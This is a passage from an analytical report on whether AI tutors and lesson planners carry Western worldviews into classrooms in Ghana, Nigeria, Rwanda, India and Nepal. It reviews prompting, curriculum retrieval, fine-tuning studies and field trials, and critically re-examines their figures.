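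In the official computing lesson plan, for example, pupils discuss the principles of keeping information confidential, accurate and available. The planner's version applies these principles to mobile-money PINs, school report cards and hospital records, and has pupils act out problems in a mixture of English and Dagbani, a language of northern Ghana. The specialists generally found the planner's lessons more local and engaging, but they thought the official plans dealt better with national priorities such as inclusion and sustainability.

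The table gives the average marks for the planner's lessons.

| Area | Computing | Science | Creative arts | Mathematics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher agency | 3.2 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 3.60 |
| Contextual relevance | 3.6 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 3.40 |
| Bias awareness | 3.4 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 3.05 |
| Linguistic responsiveness | 3.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 3.05 |
| Cultural representation | 2.4 | 2.0 | 3.4 | 1.2 | 2.25 |

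According to the paper, the specialists marked each item from 0 to 3, but the marks it reports go up to 4. The lowest average, 2.25 for cultural representation, is therefore 75% of the stated maximum, or 56% of the maximum they seem to have used. The five areas rank in the same order on both scales.

Contextual relevance covers local realities and analogies, while cultural representation includes affirming diverse identities and giving examples from several cultures. The planner was better at setting a lesson in one community than at reflecting the different communities in a class. Its design may explain this, since a teacher who names one language gets a lesson built around it. One specialist pointed out that some learners would not understand that language.

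There are reasons to be cautious about the marks. Support for translation averaged 3.75, though one specialist wrote that "most of the translations are not accurate". The planner may have gained marks on this item just for including a local language. Each subject also has only one mark per item, apparently from a single specialist, so the low marks in mathematics could reflect a strict marker. Nyaaba and Zhai, who built the planner, also co-wrote the evaluation.

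The comparison with official plans doesn't isolate the effect of the planner's prompt. The two plans had different writers, and only the planner's contained details that the specialist had just typed in. The specialists also knew which plan was which. Nyaaba and colleagues publish marks only for the planner's lessons, so there is no score for the official plans to compare with the 2.25.

An earlier test by Nyaaba and Zhai comes closer, because it compared the planner with a standard GPT model. The planner did better on cultural relevance, accuracy and fit with the curriculum, but the test covered only one Grade 7 science lesson for the Ashanti Region. The planner's advantage could also have come from either its questions or the local facts in the teacher's answers. To find out which, researchers would need a third version, in which the teacher typed the same facts into an ordinary chatbot.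 If that lesson were as good as the planner's, the facts would explain the planner's advantage, and a school could replace the planner with a one-page form.

### GenAITEd Ghana and the national curriculum

The planner depends on what a teacher tells it, while GenAITEd Ghana, a prototype for training teachers, also uses the official curriculum. In *GenAITEd Ghana* (January 2026), Nyaaba, Kyeremeh and colleagues explain that they split Ghana's syllabuses for basic schools into records. Each record gives the subject, grade, topic, competency and learning indicator (a short statement of what pupils should be able to do). When a user asks a question, the software works out what kind of help the user wants and searches for the matching record. It puts that record into a template that adds Ghanaian names, situations, proverbs and classroom terms, then sends everything to a language model.

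System prompts define the assistant's role, keep it within the curriculum and set ethical limits. A second set of prompts makes it ask follow-up questions, summarise the request and wait for the user to confirm the summary before it answers. Teacher educators can also create assistants for their own courses, such as "Mr. Nabang", which is modelled on an art education teacher.

The team mainly used GPT-4 Turbo, which also gave the four-seasons answer in the audit. They did not change the model, so any improvement has to come from the text around the question. An obvious test would be to ask about the seasons with and without that text, but the team does not report doing this.

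Curriculum records may not contain the local facts that a lesson needs. One of the official science lessons in the planner study was based on this indicator for Basic 4, the fourth year of primary school: "Demonstrate understanding of cyclic movements in the environment". The software could retrieve this record for a question about the seasons, but the model would still have to supply what the seasons are. The specialists in that study also described official lesson plans as generic.

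The evaluation covered the system's design more than its answers. The team logged in as teachers and students and found that the curriculum search worked, though they report no error rate for it, and that the feature for copying a teacher's voice was unreliable. They also compared the system's features with principles from UNESCO, the OECD and the African Union. This comparison shows, for example, that the design lets teachers review conversations, but it doesn't show whether the conversations are good.

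Five teacher educators then gave written feedback. The paper describes them in one passage as watching a recorded demonstration and in another as using the system. All five thought it fitted the curriculum well. One warned that teachers would lose trust in it if its examples felt foreign, and others worried that student teachers would rely on it too heavily. The study did not examine GenAITEd Ghana in regular classroom use or measure what anyone learned.

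The subject apps that Ghana's education ministry launched for senior high schools in 2025 could affect far more people, as they are meant for more than 68,000 teachers and 1.4 million students. The apps cover the ministry's own curriculum but depend on PlayLab AI, an outside commercial platform.

### One lesson under three sets of instructions

This invented example shows what each kind of instruction can change. A teacher in Tamale asks for a Basic 4 lesson on the seasons, with a discussion question at the end. In the first version, she gives only the topic. In the second, she adds "for a class in Ghana". In the third, she uses a tool whose system prompt describes her district, her class of 45 and the materials in the room, and includes an instruction to leave disputed family questions open. The tool also gives the model the curriculum indicator and a textbook chapter on local weather.

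The discussion question is about a girl who has planned to revise on Saturday, when her uncle needs help with planting before the rain.

| Sense of worldview | Topic only | "For a class in Ghana" | Detailed system prompt and curriculum text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural knowledge | Spring, summer, autumn and winter | A rainy season and a dry season | One rainy season in Tamale, two in the south |
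| Examples and settings | Snow and falling leaves | A cocoa farmer waiting for rain | Farmers planting maize and groundnuts near Tamale |
| Value judgements | The girl should explain that her studies come first | The girl should explain that her studies come first | Pupils give reasons for both choices |
| Teaching style | Each pupil researches a season on a tablet | Each pupil researches a season on a tablet | The teacher draws a rainfall chart on the board, and groups explain it |

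Adding the country's name corrects the main fact and replaces the snow. But it also brings in cocoa, which grows in the southern forests and would be almost as unfamiliar to a farming family in Tamale as falling leaves. The judgement about the girl stays the same here, though it could have changed, since naming a country often moves a model's survey answers towards that country's average. The teacher can't know in advance whether the judgement will change, or in which direction.

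The detailed system prompt can change all four, but only where its writer included an instruction. Without the line about family questions, the third lesson might have given the girl the same advice, even with perfect rainfall figures and local crops. The curriculum indicator provides the topic and level, and the textbook chapter provides the facts about rain, but neither mentions family members such as uncles.

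### A test tied to one country's textbooks

Researchers could adapt a method from Nepal to find out whether real models behave like this. *Assessing the Pedagogical Readiness of Large Language Models as AI Tutors* (Acharya, Bharati and colleagues, 2026) used science and mathematics questions for Grades 5 to 10 from textbooks approved by Nepal's curriculum centre. People who knew the curriculum marked four models' answers as pass or fail on seven criteria: following the prompt, factual accuracy, clarity, relevance to Nepal, interest, safety and a correct solution. An answer failed on relevance if its examples were Western or generic.

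GPT-4o passed on relevance 98% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4 95%, Qwen3 90% and Kimi K2 80%. The two leading models failed most often on clarity, about 9% of the time each, so a Nepalese school that checked only for local examples would have missed this problem.

The high marks for relevance may be partly due to the wording of the questions. One asks for an explanation of photosynthesis using plants from the Terai, Nepal's southern plain, and another states a loan amount in Nepalese rupees. These details indicate where the pupil lives, so the results don't only measure what the model writes by default. A version for Ghana should include questions with no local clues.

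Acharya and colleagues also do not state how many questions they used, which makes the smaller differences hard to judge. Kimi K2's lowest mark for relevance, 0.6129 in Grade 5 mathematics, matches 19 passes out of 31. If there were only 31 answers, the margin of error would be about 17 percentage points either way.

Ghana's curriculum council could run a stronger test by choosing 100 topics from its syllabuses and having a model write three lessons on each, one for each set of instructions in the Tamale example. Teachers from several regions would mark the 300 lessons without knowing which instructions produced them. If 60 of the default lessons passed on local relevance and 85 passed when the prompt named Ghana, the gain would be 25 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 12.

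The council would also need teachers to mark separately whether a lesson presents one side of a family disagreement as the only sensible one, which the Nepalese test did not do. Its safety criterion covered unsafe, unethical, biased or discriminatory content, and all four models got perfect marks on it. An answer that told the girl to put her studies first would probably pass too.

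## Whether training on local data shifts a model's outlook

System prompts and curriculum documents do not change the underlying model. To change its default output, a builder can train it further on local material, as developers have done for several Indian and African languages. Most of them tested whether the model had learned the language, but few checked whether its outlook had changed, for example whether the pupil in Lusaka would still be advised that the eldest daughter in her story should put her own goals first.

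### From a new model to a small adapter

The most expensive option is to train a model from scratch. The developers choose all of the text, including whose breakfasts and families it describes. But a competitive model needs trillions of tokens, and no African language has anywhere near that much digital text. MADLAD-400, a large collection of web text, has 1.8 billion documents in English but fewer than 180,000 (less than 0.01% as many) in some of the ten languages in *AFRILANGTUTOR*. A new African model would therefore still have to learn mostly from text in English, French or Arabic.

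Continued pretraining takes a finished model and trains it further to predict the next token in more raw text, for example in Hausa. For a model of a given size, the computation required is roughly proportional to the number of tokens. Training AfriqueQwen on 26 billion extra tokens therefore took about 1/385 of the computation needed to train the same model on 10 trillion.

Fine-tuning needs far less text, often only a few thousand questions with good answers. Training raises the probability the model assigns to each token in those answers. Some developers also use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to the same question and trains the model to favour the better one.

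Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) makes fine-tuning cheaper by freezing the model's own numbers and training a small add-on, called an adapter. A model keeps most of its numbers in large tables called weight matrices. A matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 16,777,216 numbers, and full fine-tuning can change all of them. LoRA trains two thin matrices instead: B, with 4,096 rows and r columns, and A, with r rows and 4,096 columns. Their product is a full-sized correction:

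new W = W + (α / r) × B × A

The rank r limits how many independent patterns the correction can combine, and α sets the correction's strength. With r = 8, the two thin matrices have 2 × 8 × 4,096 = 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many as the original 4,096 × 4,096 matrix. A developer can keep one copy of the model and load a different adapter for each country.

Using LoRA instead of full fine-tuning saves computing resources and need not lower quality much. On a measure of overlap with reference answers, the Llama model in *AFRILANGTUTOR* scored 25.5 before fine-tuning, 28.5 after LoRA and 28.9 after full fine-tuning.

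### Six models built for India

The closest available test of how local training affects a model's outlook comes from India. *Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2026) compared six models built for Indian users with six global ones. Four of the Indian models were adapted from global models in the comparison, so the researchers could see what had changed. Like much of Africa, India has many languages, widespread schooling in English and developers who rely on models from abroad.

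The first test used the ten World Values Survey questions behind the map of values. By default, the average American was closer to the average Indian than any of the Indian models was. Telling the models to answer as an average Indian moved the global ones about 20% closer to India but the Indian ones only 6%. Asking in Hindi moved the Indian models 18% closer, but mainly because it moved them towards the United States. Under some prompts, Sarvam-M, the largest Indian model, was closer to India than the average American was, but Mistral 3.1, the model it was built on, was closer still.

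The second test used 94 questions from the Pew Global Attitudes Survey on which Indians and Americans differ. Agarwal and colleagues scored the similarity between two sets of answers from 0 to 1 and calculated which country a model leaned towards:

lean = (similarity to India − similarity to US) / (1 − similarity between India and US)

No model leaned significantly towards India by default. On a scale from −1 (fully American) to 1 (fully Indian), the researchers calculated a lean of −0.22 for Sarvam-M by working question by question. Using averages gives a similar result. Sarvam-M's average similarity was 0.44 to India and 0.55 to the United States, a difference of −0.11. The two countries' similarity to each other was 0.48, and dividing −0.11 by 1 − 0.48 gives a lean of −0.21.

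The table compares each of the four Indian models with its parent. The last two columns give the percentage of correct answers about Indian customs and etiquette.

| Parent → Indian model | Similarity to Indian opinion | Similarity to US opinion | Customs | Etiquette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 → Gajendra | 0.47 → 0.61 | 0.51 → 0.61 | 57 → 45 | 36 → 37 |
| Llama 2 → Airavata | 0.47 → 0.58 | 0.51 → 0.59 | 57 → 52 | 36 → 36 |
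| Gemma → Aryabhatta | 0.23 → 0.59 | 0.34 → 0.57 | 50 → 53 | 48 → 38 |
| Mistral 3.1 → Sarvam-M | 0.33 → 0.44 | 0.43 → 0.55 | 81 → 79 | 61 → 35 |

On these 94 questions, all four Indian models were closer to Indian opinion than their parent models were. Three of them, and a fourth Indian model called Nanda, were also closer to Indian opinion than Americans were. The study's headline claim that an American is a better stand-in for an Indian than any Indian model is true of the ten-question map but not of these questions.

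The rise in similarity to Indian opinion is weak evidence that the training gave the models Indian values, because similarity to American opinion rose as well. The most likely explanation is that the weaker models spread their answers more evenly over the options, which makes them moderately similar to everyone. Of the six Indian models, Gajendra, Aryabhatta and Airavata were the most similar to Indian opinion, but they also had the least knowledge of Indian customs.

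The customs test had only 46 questions about India, so Aryabhatta's 3-point gain amounts to about one question and Gajendra's loss to about six. The researchers call even Sarvam-M's 2-point loss significant, but only because they treated 120 repetitions of each question as separate evidence. The comparison with the parent models is also inexact. Indian developers often started from a raw model, but Agarwal and colleagues compared the result with the version the original company had trained to follow instructions. Some of the losses may therefore come from weaker instruction training.

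Sarvam-M's drop in etiquette scores is harder to dismiss. Over 29 scenarios, its score fell from 61% to 35%, close to the 33% expected from guessing. In one scenario, a guest in India passes the salt using only her left hand, which many Indians consider disrespectful. Mistral correctly called this unacceptable, but Sarvam-M approved of it. When the questions stated the relevant rule, Sarvam-M got 64% right. A builder could therefore gain more by putting local rules in the system prompt than Sarvam-M's developers gained by training.

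On one of the Pew questions, 53% of Indians and 17% of Americans said military rule would be a good way to govern. Sarvam-M gave 98% of its probability to "very bad". This counts as a failure of alignment with Indian opinion, although many civics teachers in Delhi would find the answer acceptable.

Agarwal and colleagues also had 115 Indians write short essays on subjects such as a favourite food or festival. Some wrote unaided, and others got suggestions from GPT-4o or Sarvam-M. For foods and public figures, 92% of Sarvam-M's first suggestions were not Indian. They included pizza, sushi and Oprah Winfrey. Sarvam-M also suggested a barbecue to a participant writing about India's Independence Day. When the researchers told it that the writer was Indian, all its first suggestions were Indian, but it described them in clichés such as "spices that tell a story".

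The essays written with Sarvam-M, the local model, were slightly more similar to the unaided ones than those written with GPT-4o (0.575 against 0.559). The difference is statistically significant, but a pupil in Lusaka who accepts a tutor's suggestions for her composition would probably not notice a gain this small.

The results may not carry over to African languages. Hindi has far more digital text than Igbo or Wolof, so African developers have less to train on. However, several Indian developers relied on translated instructions, whereas AfriqueQwen's developers used a large amount of raw African text. It is also less clear whose opinions an African-language model should match. A Swahili model would serve both Tanzania and Kenya, where adults differ sharply over whether parents may hit their children.

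### Training on survey answers

If learning Hindi does not bring a model closer to Indian opinion, a developer could train it on people's opinions directly. In September 2026, Czolgowski and Iyasele did this with survey answers from the United States, China and Slovakia. They used Slovakia in place of Poland, which was missing from the latest World Values Survey, and included no African country.

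Researchers divided survey respondents into 63 groups by country, sex, age and education, and asked each model how important God is in the life of a person from each group. For Bielik, a Polish model, the five worst-served groups were all Americans aged 18 to 64. The researchers then made 1,180 training examples by pairing each of 236 other survey questions, none about religion, with the most common answer in each of those five groups. LoRA training took less than 14 minutes on a single graphics chip.

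Bielik's misalignment on the question about God, measured by the normalised Wasserstein distance, then fell for all five groups, by an average of 16.8%. But it rose for 20 of the 23 Chinese groups, and the average change across all 23 was an increase of 50.2%. The five groups with the greatest misalignment after the training were all Chinese people aged 50 or over. For Chinese men over 65 with little schooling, the distance more than tripled.

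The 16.8% therefore describes only the groups that the researchers had set out to help. The average distance fell by 0.058 for these five and rose by 0.019 for the other 58. Over all 63 groups, this gives an average change of

(5 × −0.058 + 58 × 0.019) / 63 = +0.013

Misalignment as a whole went up slightly, although the change for the other 58 groups was too small to be statistically reliable.

Czolgowski and Iyasele conclude that Bielik learned how the American groups answer in general and applied this to religion. A simpler explanation is that it learned to give higher numbers for every group. That would make its answers more accurate for Americans, 39% of whom rate God's importance at 10, and for Slovaks, whose average is 6.4, but less accurate for the Chinese, more than half of whom answer 1. This explanation fits the results, since Bielik improved on 20 of the 23 Slovak groups without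 any Slovak training data.

The same method failed on Qwen3-4B, a smaller Chinese model. The groups whose answers it matched worst were all Chinese men, and training on their answers increased its misalignment with them by 13.9% on average. With only five groups, the increase could be due to chance. A developer in Accra who trained a tutor on Ghanaian answers would need to check whether the tutor's answers had moved closer to Ghanaians' answers and how its match with other groups had changed.

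Separate adapters might prevent one country's training from harming another's. In *Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained one adapter for each culture, and the model chose among them by guessing the culture from the user's text. On the Chinese tasks, detecting spam and gender bias, this method averaged 49.6, compared with 36.4 for the best rival method. These tasks are weak evidence about values, and the study included no sub-Saharan culture.

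Training on several cultures together isn't always harmful. With one of the rival methods, a model trained on five cultures at once beat single-culture models on the Arabic, Bengali and Chinese tasks but lost to them on the Spanish and Turkish ones. A system that guesses the culture from the text could guess wrong for a pupil in Kano who writes in plain English. A tutor's builder usually knows which country the tool is for and could load that country's adapter instead.

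Even a correctly chosen adapter can treat everyone in a country as alike. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, fine-tuned models on World Values Survey answers from twelve countries, including Nigeria. Each model read a short description of a real respondent, covering such things as age, religion and trust in others, and predicted that person's answers to new questions. Ziaei measured how much of the variety in people's answers survived:

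spread kept = standard deviation of model's answers / standard deviation of people's answers

The accuracy of the best model, based on Llama 3.1 70B, rose from 49.7% to 57.9% after the survey training. Always giving the most common answer to each question would score 52.6%. The model's answers varied half as much as people's overall, but only 11% as much for Nigeria, compared with 70% to 87% for the Western countries. If Nigerians' answers to a ten-point question had a standard deviation of 3, the model's would have one of about 0.3, so nearly every simulated Nigerian would give the same answer. Making the model's word choice more random did not restore the variety.

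This training succeeded by the usual measures, since the model was right more often and its answers were closer to people's on average. But a tutor built on it might tell a class of Muslims and Christians in Kaduna what "Nigerians" think, as if the pupils' families all agreed. The experiment tested how well the model predicted the answers of people described to it, so it does not show what advice the model would give a pupil when not asked to imagine a respondent.

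### Conversations instead of survey answers

Training on simulated conversations gave a more encouraging result. In *Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models*, Liu, Korhonen and Gurevych (2025) had a large Llama model play both sides of everyday conversations set in the United Kingdom, China, Germany, Mexico and Japan. In one type of scene, a senior researcher and a junior colleague discuss a project. A model then labelled the intention behind each turn, such as showing humility towards an older person. The researchers used LoRA to train seven smaller models on the conversations and labels.

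The models answered 44 survey questions about social values, using 1,000 personas per country based on real respondents. After training, six of the seven models moved closer to the survey answers. Llama 3.1 8B improved the most, matching individual respondents' answers 39.7% of the time, up from 31.6%. Mistral 7B hardly changed, and Qwen2.5 7B got slightly worse.

Two further experiments make it more likely that the content of the conversations mattered. Training Llama on mathematics problems in a similar format raised the match to only 32.6% or 32.9%, so most of the gain did not come simply from extra training. Training on the conversations without the labels gave a match of 34.5%, and training on the labels without the conversations gave 31.2%. The models apparently needed training on the behaviour and its explanation together.

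However, the test was not fully independent of the training. The instructions to the large model included each country's position on the World Values Survey map, and the researchers then measured success with the same survey. Some of the gain may come from passing the survey's findings to the smaller models through invented dialogue.

Liu and colleagues left cultures with little digital text for later work. Their method would be riskier there because it can pass on only what the large model has already learned, including its errors. When models explained Igbo customs in English, their explanations were mostly invented. If such a model wrote 1,000 conversations between Igbo relatives at a funeral, the smaller model could learn the inventions as thoroughly as the facts. Liu and colleagues suggest using real human interactions, which for an AI tutor in Africa could mean conversations between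 teachers and pupils, recorded with their permission.

### What developers trained African-language models to do

*AFRILANGTUTOR* comes closest to a tutor among recent African-language models. Its developers collected 194,792 dictionary entries in ten languages, including Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Swahili and Yoruba, and had native speakers check them. Gemini 2.5 Pro then turned entries into learner-tutor conversations, such as quizzes, corrections and notes on when to use a word. The developers fine-tuned two models on about 37,700 of these conversations and used 31,000 pairs of answers for direct preference optimization (DPO).

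The training clearly helped with the task, raising the average score over the ten languages from 58.5 to 69.9 for Llama 3 8B and from 59.9 to 65.9 for Gemma 3 12B. GPT-5.2 scored each answer on how well it followed the learner's request, how completely it taught the point, whether its language and cultural details were right, and how naturally it read. None of these criteria covers a tutor's judgements about family, obedience or religion, so the results don't show whether the models' values changed.

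The tutor also teaches in English, for English speakers who are beginning to learn an African language. A Hausa-speaking pupil in Kano who wants photosynthesis explained in Hausa would need a different tool.

The training could still have affected the models' outlook on teaching. In every DPO pair, the preferred answer came from Gemini and the rejected one from a small Llama or Gemma model. Training on these pairs moves a tutor towards the kind of explanation Gemini gives. Native speakers rated 100 samples in each language, but they did not choose the preferred answers. If teachers in Ibadan had chosen them, the same method might have produced a tutor with a different teaching style.

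Other African projects measured even less that is relevant to worldview. *The African Languages Lab* (2025) fine-tuned a model to translate 31 languages and raised its average score by 15.3 points on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a 100-point scale. Its dataset includes 563 million tokens of Xhosa but only 2 million of Kiluba, a language of the Democratic Republic of Congo. The comparison by Azime and colleagues covers more tasks, but they all test skills rather than worldview: recognising a request or a topic, judging whether one sentence follows from another, reading, general knowledge, mathematics and translation.

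These choices are typical of the field. *Charting the Landscape of African NLP* (2025), a review of five years of research on African language technology, describes work on translation, sentiment, question answering and reasoning. It calls for realistic multicultural datasets to supplement translated ones. AfriqueQwen is a partial exception, because Igbo speakers tested its knowledge of their culture, though not its values.

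Nobody has established whether a model trained on African text gives different advice from its parent. A first check would be simple, since anyone can download AfriqueQwen and its parent, Qwen 3. A researcher could give both models the composition about the eldest daughter 50 times and have Zambian teachers read the feedback without knowing which model wrote it. AfriqueQwen would first need some training in following instructions, or the teachers would mostly be comparing how well the models follow a prompt.

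### Why the old outlook survives

Agarwal and colleagues blame the training data. Nearly all of the Indian developers fine-tuned their models on instructions that were either translated from English or very few compared with the mostly Western text used in the original training. For example, the makers of Nanda, Airavata and Gajendra used machine translations of English instruction sets.

The argument about translation is convincing. Training on American conversations translated into Hausa teaches the model Hausa words and sentence structure but, if anything, strengthens its tendency to choose American subjects, so there was little reason to expect it to bring a model closer to Indian opinion.

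A small dataset seems to change a model's opinions more easily than it adds to its knowledge. A model can't learn hundreds of customs from a few thousand examples that don't mention them, and Agarwal's team found little or no gain in knowledge. But fewer than 1,200 survey answers were enough to change Bielik's answers about how religious Americans, Slovaks and Chinese people are, though the change was clumsy. A small dataset can therefore shift a model's outlook if the data is about values.

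Two results from India also suggest that a foreign parent model is not the only cause. Krutrim-2 leaned clearly towards American opinion, although an Indian company apparently trained it from scratch, which would rule out inheritance from a parent. Its developers may still have used a great deal of English web text, and the general imbalance of the data could explain the lean. Aya, a global model with a large multilingual training set, also leaned clearly towards American opinion.

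Instruction training is another possible explanation. Ziaei tested one Llama model in its raw state and after each later stage of training. The raw model's answers had 1.22 times the spread of people's answers. The first stage of instruction training cut this to 0.59, with almost no gain in accuracy, and opened a gap between Western and other countries. Some of the lost variety was probably noise, since the raw model varied more than people do. Still, the loss came before any survey training, and a shortage of local text can't explain it, because the raw model had learned from the same text. *The Alignment Veto* (2025), which uses the World Values Survey and the Arab Opinion Index, similarly argues that safety training suppresses cultural knowledge a model already has.

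If this is right, an African developer who starts from a finished chat model inherits the narrowing. Starting from the base model would avoid it, but the developer would then have to do all the instruction training, and translated English instructions might bring the narrowing back.

Some evidence also suggests that the content of training data matters more than its language. Czolgowski and Iyasele describe an experiment by Yuu Jinnai on Japanese moral judgements. A model fine-tuned on English text that reflected Japanese norms did better than one fine-tuned on Japanese text that reflected Western norms. Teachers in Ghana, Nigeria and Zambia already write a great deal of feedback in English, so African developers could train on it without waiting for a large collection of Twi or Bemba text.

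An experiment could separate these explanations by fine-tuning four copies of one model on 1,000 dialogues each. The first copy would be trained on American tutoring dialogues translated into Hausa, the second on dialogues written in Hausa by teachers in Kano, the third on English translations of the teachers' dialogues, and the fourth on dialogues about algebra only. If the second and third copies gave similar advice about family and the first gave different advice, content would matter more than language. At ten dialogues an hour, the teachers' set would take 100 hours to write. Several teachers should answer the same pupil's question, so that the model also learns where people in Kano disagree.

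## Field trials in Nigeria, Ghana and Rwanda, and what they leave unmeasured

The content of a tutor's answers, like that of a textbook, is weak evidence of their effect on pupils, so researchers have to follow the pupils. They have done this in randomised trials in Nigeria and Ghana, and the partners in a large Rwandan programme reported first-year results in November 2026. Each project aimed mainly to improve learning or teaching.

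### Copilot after school in Benin City

*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) reports a World Bank trial in nine public secondary schools in Benin City, Edo State, Nigeria. In June and July 2024, pupils aged about 15 could attend twelve 90-minute sessions over six weeks. They worked in pairs on topics from the national English syllabus, using Microsoft Copilot, a free general-purpose chatbot that ran on GPT-4.

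After three days of training, teachers opened each session with a prepared prompt and then walked round the room to keep the pairs on task, but did not give the lessons themselves. The prompts instructed Copilot to act as a tutor instead of giving answers, and included names and customs from southern Nigeria. The trial therefore tested a partly localised tutor and can't show what effect Copilot's default output would have had. Teachers also warned pupils that the chatbot could invent facts or give biased answers, which may have made them more wary of what it said.

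In the trial reported in *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, a lottery gave 657 of 1,328 volunteers a place, while the other 671 had only their normal classes. On a paper test at the end, pupils with a place scored 0.31 standard deviations higher overall, with gains of 0.24 in English, 0.14 in digital skills and 0.31 in knowledge of AI. They also scored 0.21 higher in their school's own English exam. The median effect in a review of education trials in low- and middle-income countries was 0.10. San Martin and Sajid (2025) checked the paper for the World Bank, reran the code and reproduced every result.

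But rerunning the code can't recover the scores of pupils who missed the test. Only 64% of pupils with a place took it, and 50% of the others. A common check removes the best scorers from the group with less dropout until both groups have the same share of pupils left. De Simone and colleagues report that the effect stays between 0.26 and 0.33 under this kind of check, which is a narrow range for such uneven dropout. To match the 50%, they would have to remove about 22% of the tutored pupils who took the test. If scores follow a bell curve, removing the top 22% lowers a group's average by about 0.38 standard deviations, which is more than the whole effect. Their version accounts for each pupil's school, which may explain part of the difference.

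Giving more weight to pupils who resembled those who dropped out reduced the estimated gain in the school exam from 0.21 to 0.13, and leaving out the largest school reduced the estimated overall effect from 0.31 to 0.16. The programme probably helped, but the size of the gain is uncertain. Pupils with a place in the programme also got up to 18 extra hours of English with a teacher in the room, so the trial cannot separate the chatbot's effect from that of the extra time.

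Stronger pupils gained more, as they had from the English textbooks in rural Kenya. The effect was 0.15 larger for each additional standard deviation in a pupil's earlier exam score. Pupils from better-off homes also gained more.

### Rori in Ghana

Henkel, Horne-Robinson and colleagues (2024), in *Effective and Scalable Math Support*, tested Rori, the mathematics tutor on WhatsApp, in 11 schools run by Rising Academies, the network that created it. They assigned five schools to use Rori and six to carry on as before. From February to August 2023, pupils in the Rori schools borrowed a phone for two 30-minute sessions a week during study hall. Teachers helped only with technical problems. Rori uses several language-processing methods, including language models, but Henkel and colleagues do not name the models.

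Of the 637 pupils who took the first test, 477 also took the last. The average score out of 35 rose by 5.13 points with Rori and by 2.12 without it, a difference of about 3 points, or 0.36 standard deviations. As in Benin City, the pupils with the tutor also had extra practice time, so the difference may not be due to the tutor alone. More pupils also dropped out of the group with Rori (30%) than the group without it (20%).

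Henkel and colleagues calculated the statistical significance as if they had assigned each pupil separately. But pupils in one school share teachers and neighbourhoods, so 43 pupils from the same school provide less information than 43 from different schools. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the variance of the result by

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of pupils in each school or class and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 43 pupils per school and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 5.2. The margin of error then grows from about 1.2 points to about 3.2, after allowing for the small number of schools, and the gain of 3 points is no longer clearly different from zero. A lower correlation would make the result firmer. The gain is promising, but 11 schools are too few to settle it.

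Rori has since spread to more classrooms. Edwards (2025), in *Why AI can’t transform classrooms until it learns local languages*, reports that many of the Ghanaian pupils who use it have never had technology support their learning before. These pupils have little to compare it with, so they could be more inclined to trust its answers.

### Chidi in Rwanda

The Rwandan programme is mainly for adults. In November 2025 the government, Anthropic and the training company ALX announced a pilot with Chidi, a tutor built on Claude. According to *ALX, Anthropic, and The Government of Rwanda Launch Landmark AI Learning Initiative*, from Rwanda's Ministry of Education, the plan was to try Chidi in higher education and to train up to 2,000 educators and some civil servants to use AI tools. Those who finished the training would get a year of access to Claude. School pupils would mostly encounter the model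 indirectly, through lessons their teachers had planned with it.

ALX describes Chidi as a tutor that asks questions instead of giving direct answers. This design reflects a view of how people should learn, which the partners are deliberately spreading. The approach may suit Rwanda's competence-based curriculum, but the partners would have to ask learners and teachers to find out whether they came to prefer it.

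The early figures came from ALX's own learners in several countries. Anthropic reported over 1,100 conversations, nearly 4,000 learning sessions and positive experiences for nine out of ten users. TechArena (2025) reported the sessions as over 4,000 "chats" within 48 hours, so it is unclear what counts as a session. These figures are evidence that people tried the tool and that most who gave an opinion liked it, but not that anyone learned more than they would have without it.

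In February 2026 Anthropic and Rwanda signed a three-year agreement that extended their partnership to health and public services. On 30 November, *ALX, Anthropic and Rwanda Report First-Year Results of AI Learning Partnership* (Whitehead, 2026) reported that the three partners had presented results from the first year. These results are the partners' own progress report, not an independent evaluation. Tech Labari's *ALX, Anthropic and Rwanda Launch Landmark AI Learning Initiative* describes a working group of the three partners that would document the findings, which would then shape national policy and a planned "Chidi for Schools". The partners run the programme, so they know it best, but they also have an interest in its success. Such a report can establish how many teachers took part and what they thought of the programme, but any claim about learning would need a comparison group.

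### The outcomes that nobody measured

| Programme | Outcomes | Attitudes, identity or views of local knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot in Benin City | English, digital skills, knowledge of AI, school English exam | None reported |
| Rori in Ghana | A 35-question mathematics test | None |
| Chidi, early figures | Conversations, sessions, users' experience | Only opinions of the tool |

Neither trial measured whether pupils' values changed, whether they saw themselves differently or whether they thought less of what people around them know. The early figures for Chidi do not cover these changes either. The trials therefore provide no evidence on whether AI tutors change pupils' outlook.

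The omission would have been easy to avoid in Benin City. Pupils already filled in questionnaires before and after the programme that collected information about their backgrounds, and ten more questions might have taken five minutes. The World Bank team did publish some pupils' opinions. In its blog post *From chalkboards to chatbots*, a pupil named Omorogbe Uyiosa says that AI "can be anything you want it to be", depending on the prompt. He evidently saw the tool as something he controlled, but one remark can't represent the views of several hundred pupils.

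Trials of AI in education can measure more than test scores. *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price* (Barshay, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which students found AI-assisted classes less interesting, less enjoyable and less important. These ratings measure attitudes to lessons rather than a worldview, but researchers could add questions about family duties or local knowledge to the same questionnaire.

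### A mathematics tutor and an open-ended chatbot

The risk probably differs between Rori and Copilot. Rori takes pupils through more than 500 short lessons, each with an explanation and practice questions. A pupil who gets stuck receives a hint and then a worked solution. Someone could check the lessons in advance, as a ministry checks a textbook. Reading 500 lessons at five minutes each would take about 42 hours.

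The content is also narrower. A lesson on fractions may use an unfamiliar example, such as a pizza or a baseball game, but it seldom gives the tutor a reason to comment on how a daughter should treat her brothers. English lessons do so much more often. In Benin City, the pairs could also continue the conversation after the teacher's first prompt, so nobody could read all of Copilot's replies beforehand.

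In an invented example, a pupil reads 500 replies in a term. If 2% of a chatbot's replies present a Western practice as universal, she will see about ten such replies. If the rate for a mathematics tutor is 0.1%, she will probably see none. Nobody has measured either rate in these programmes, and ten such replies may not affect her.

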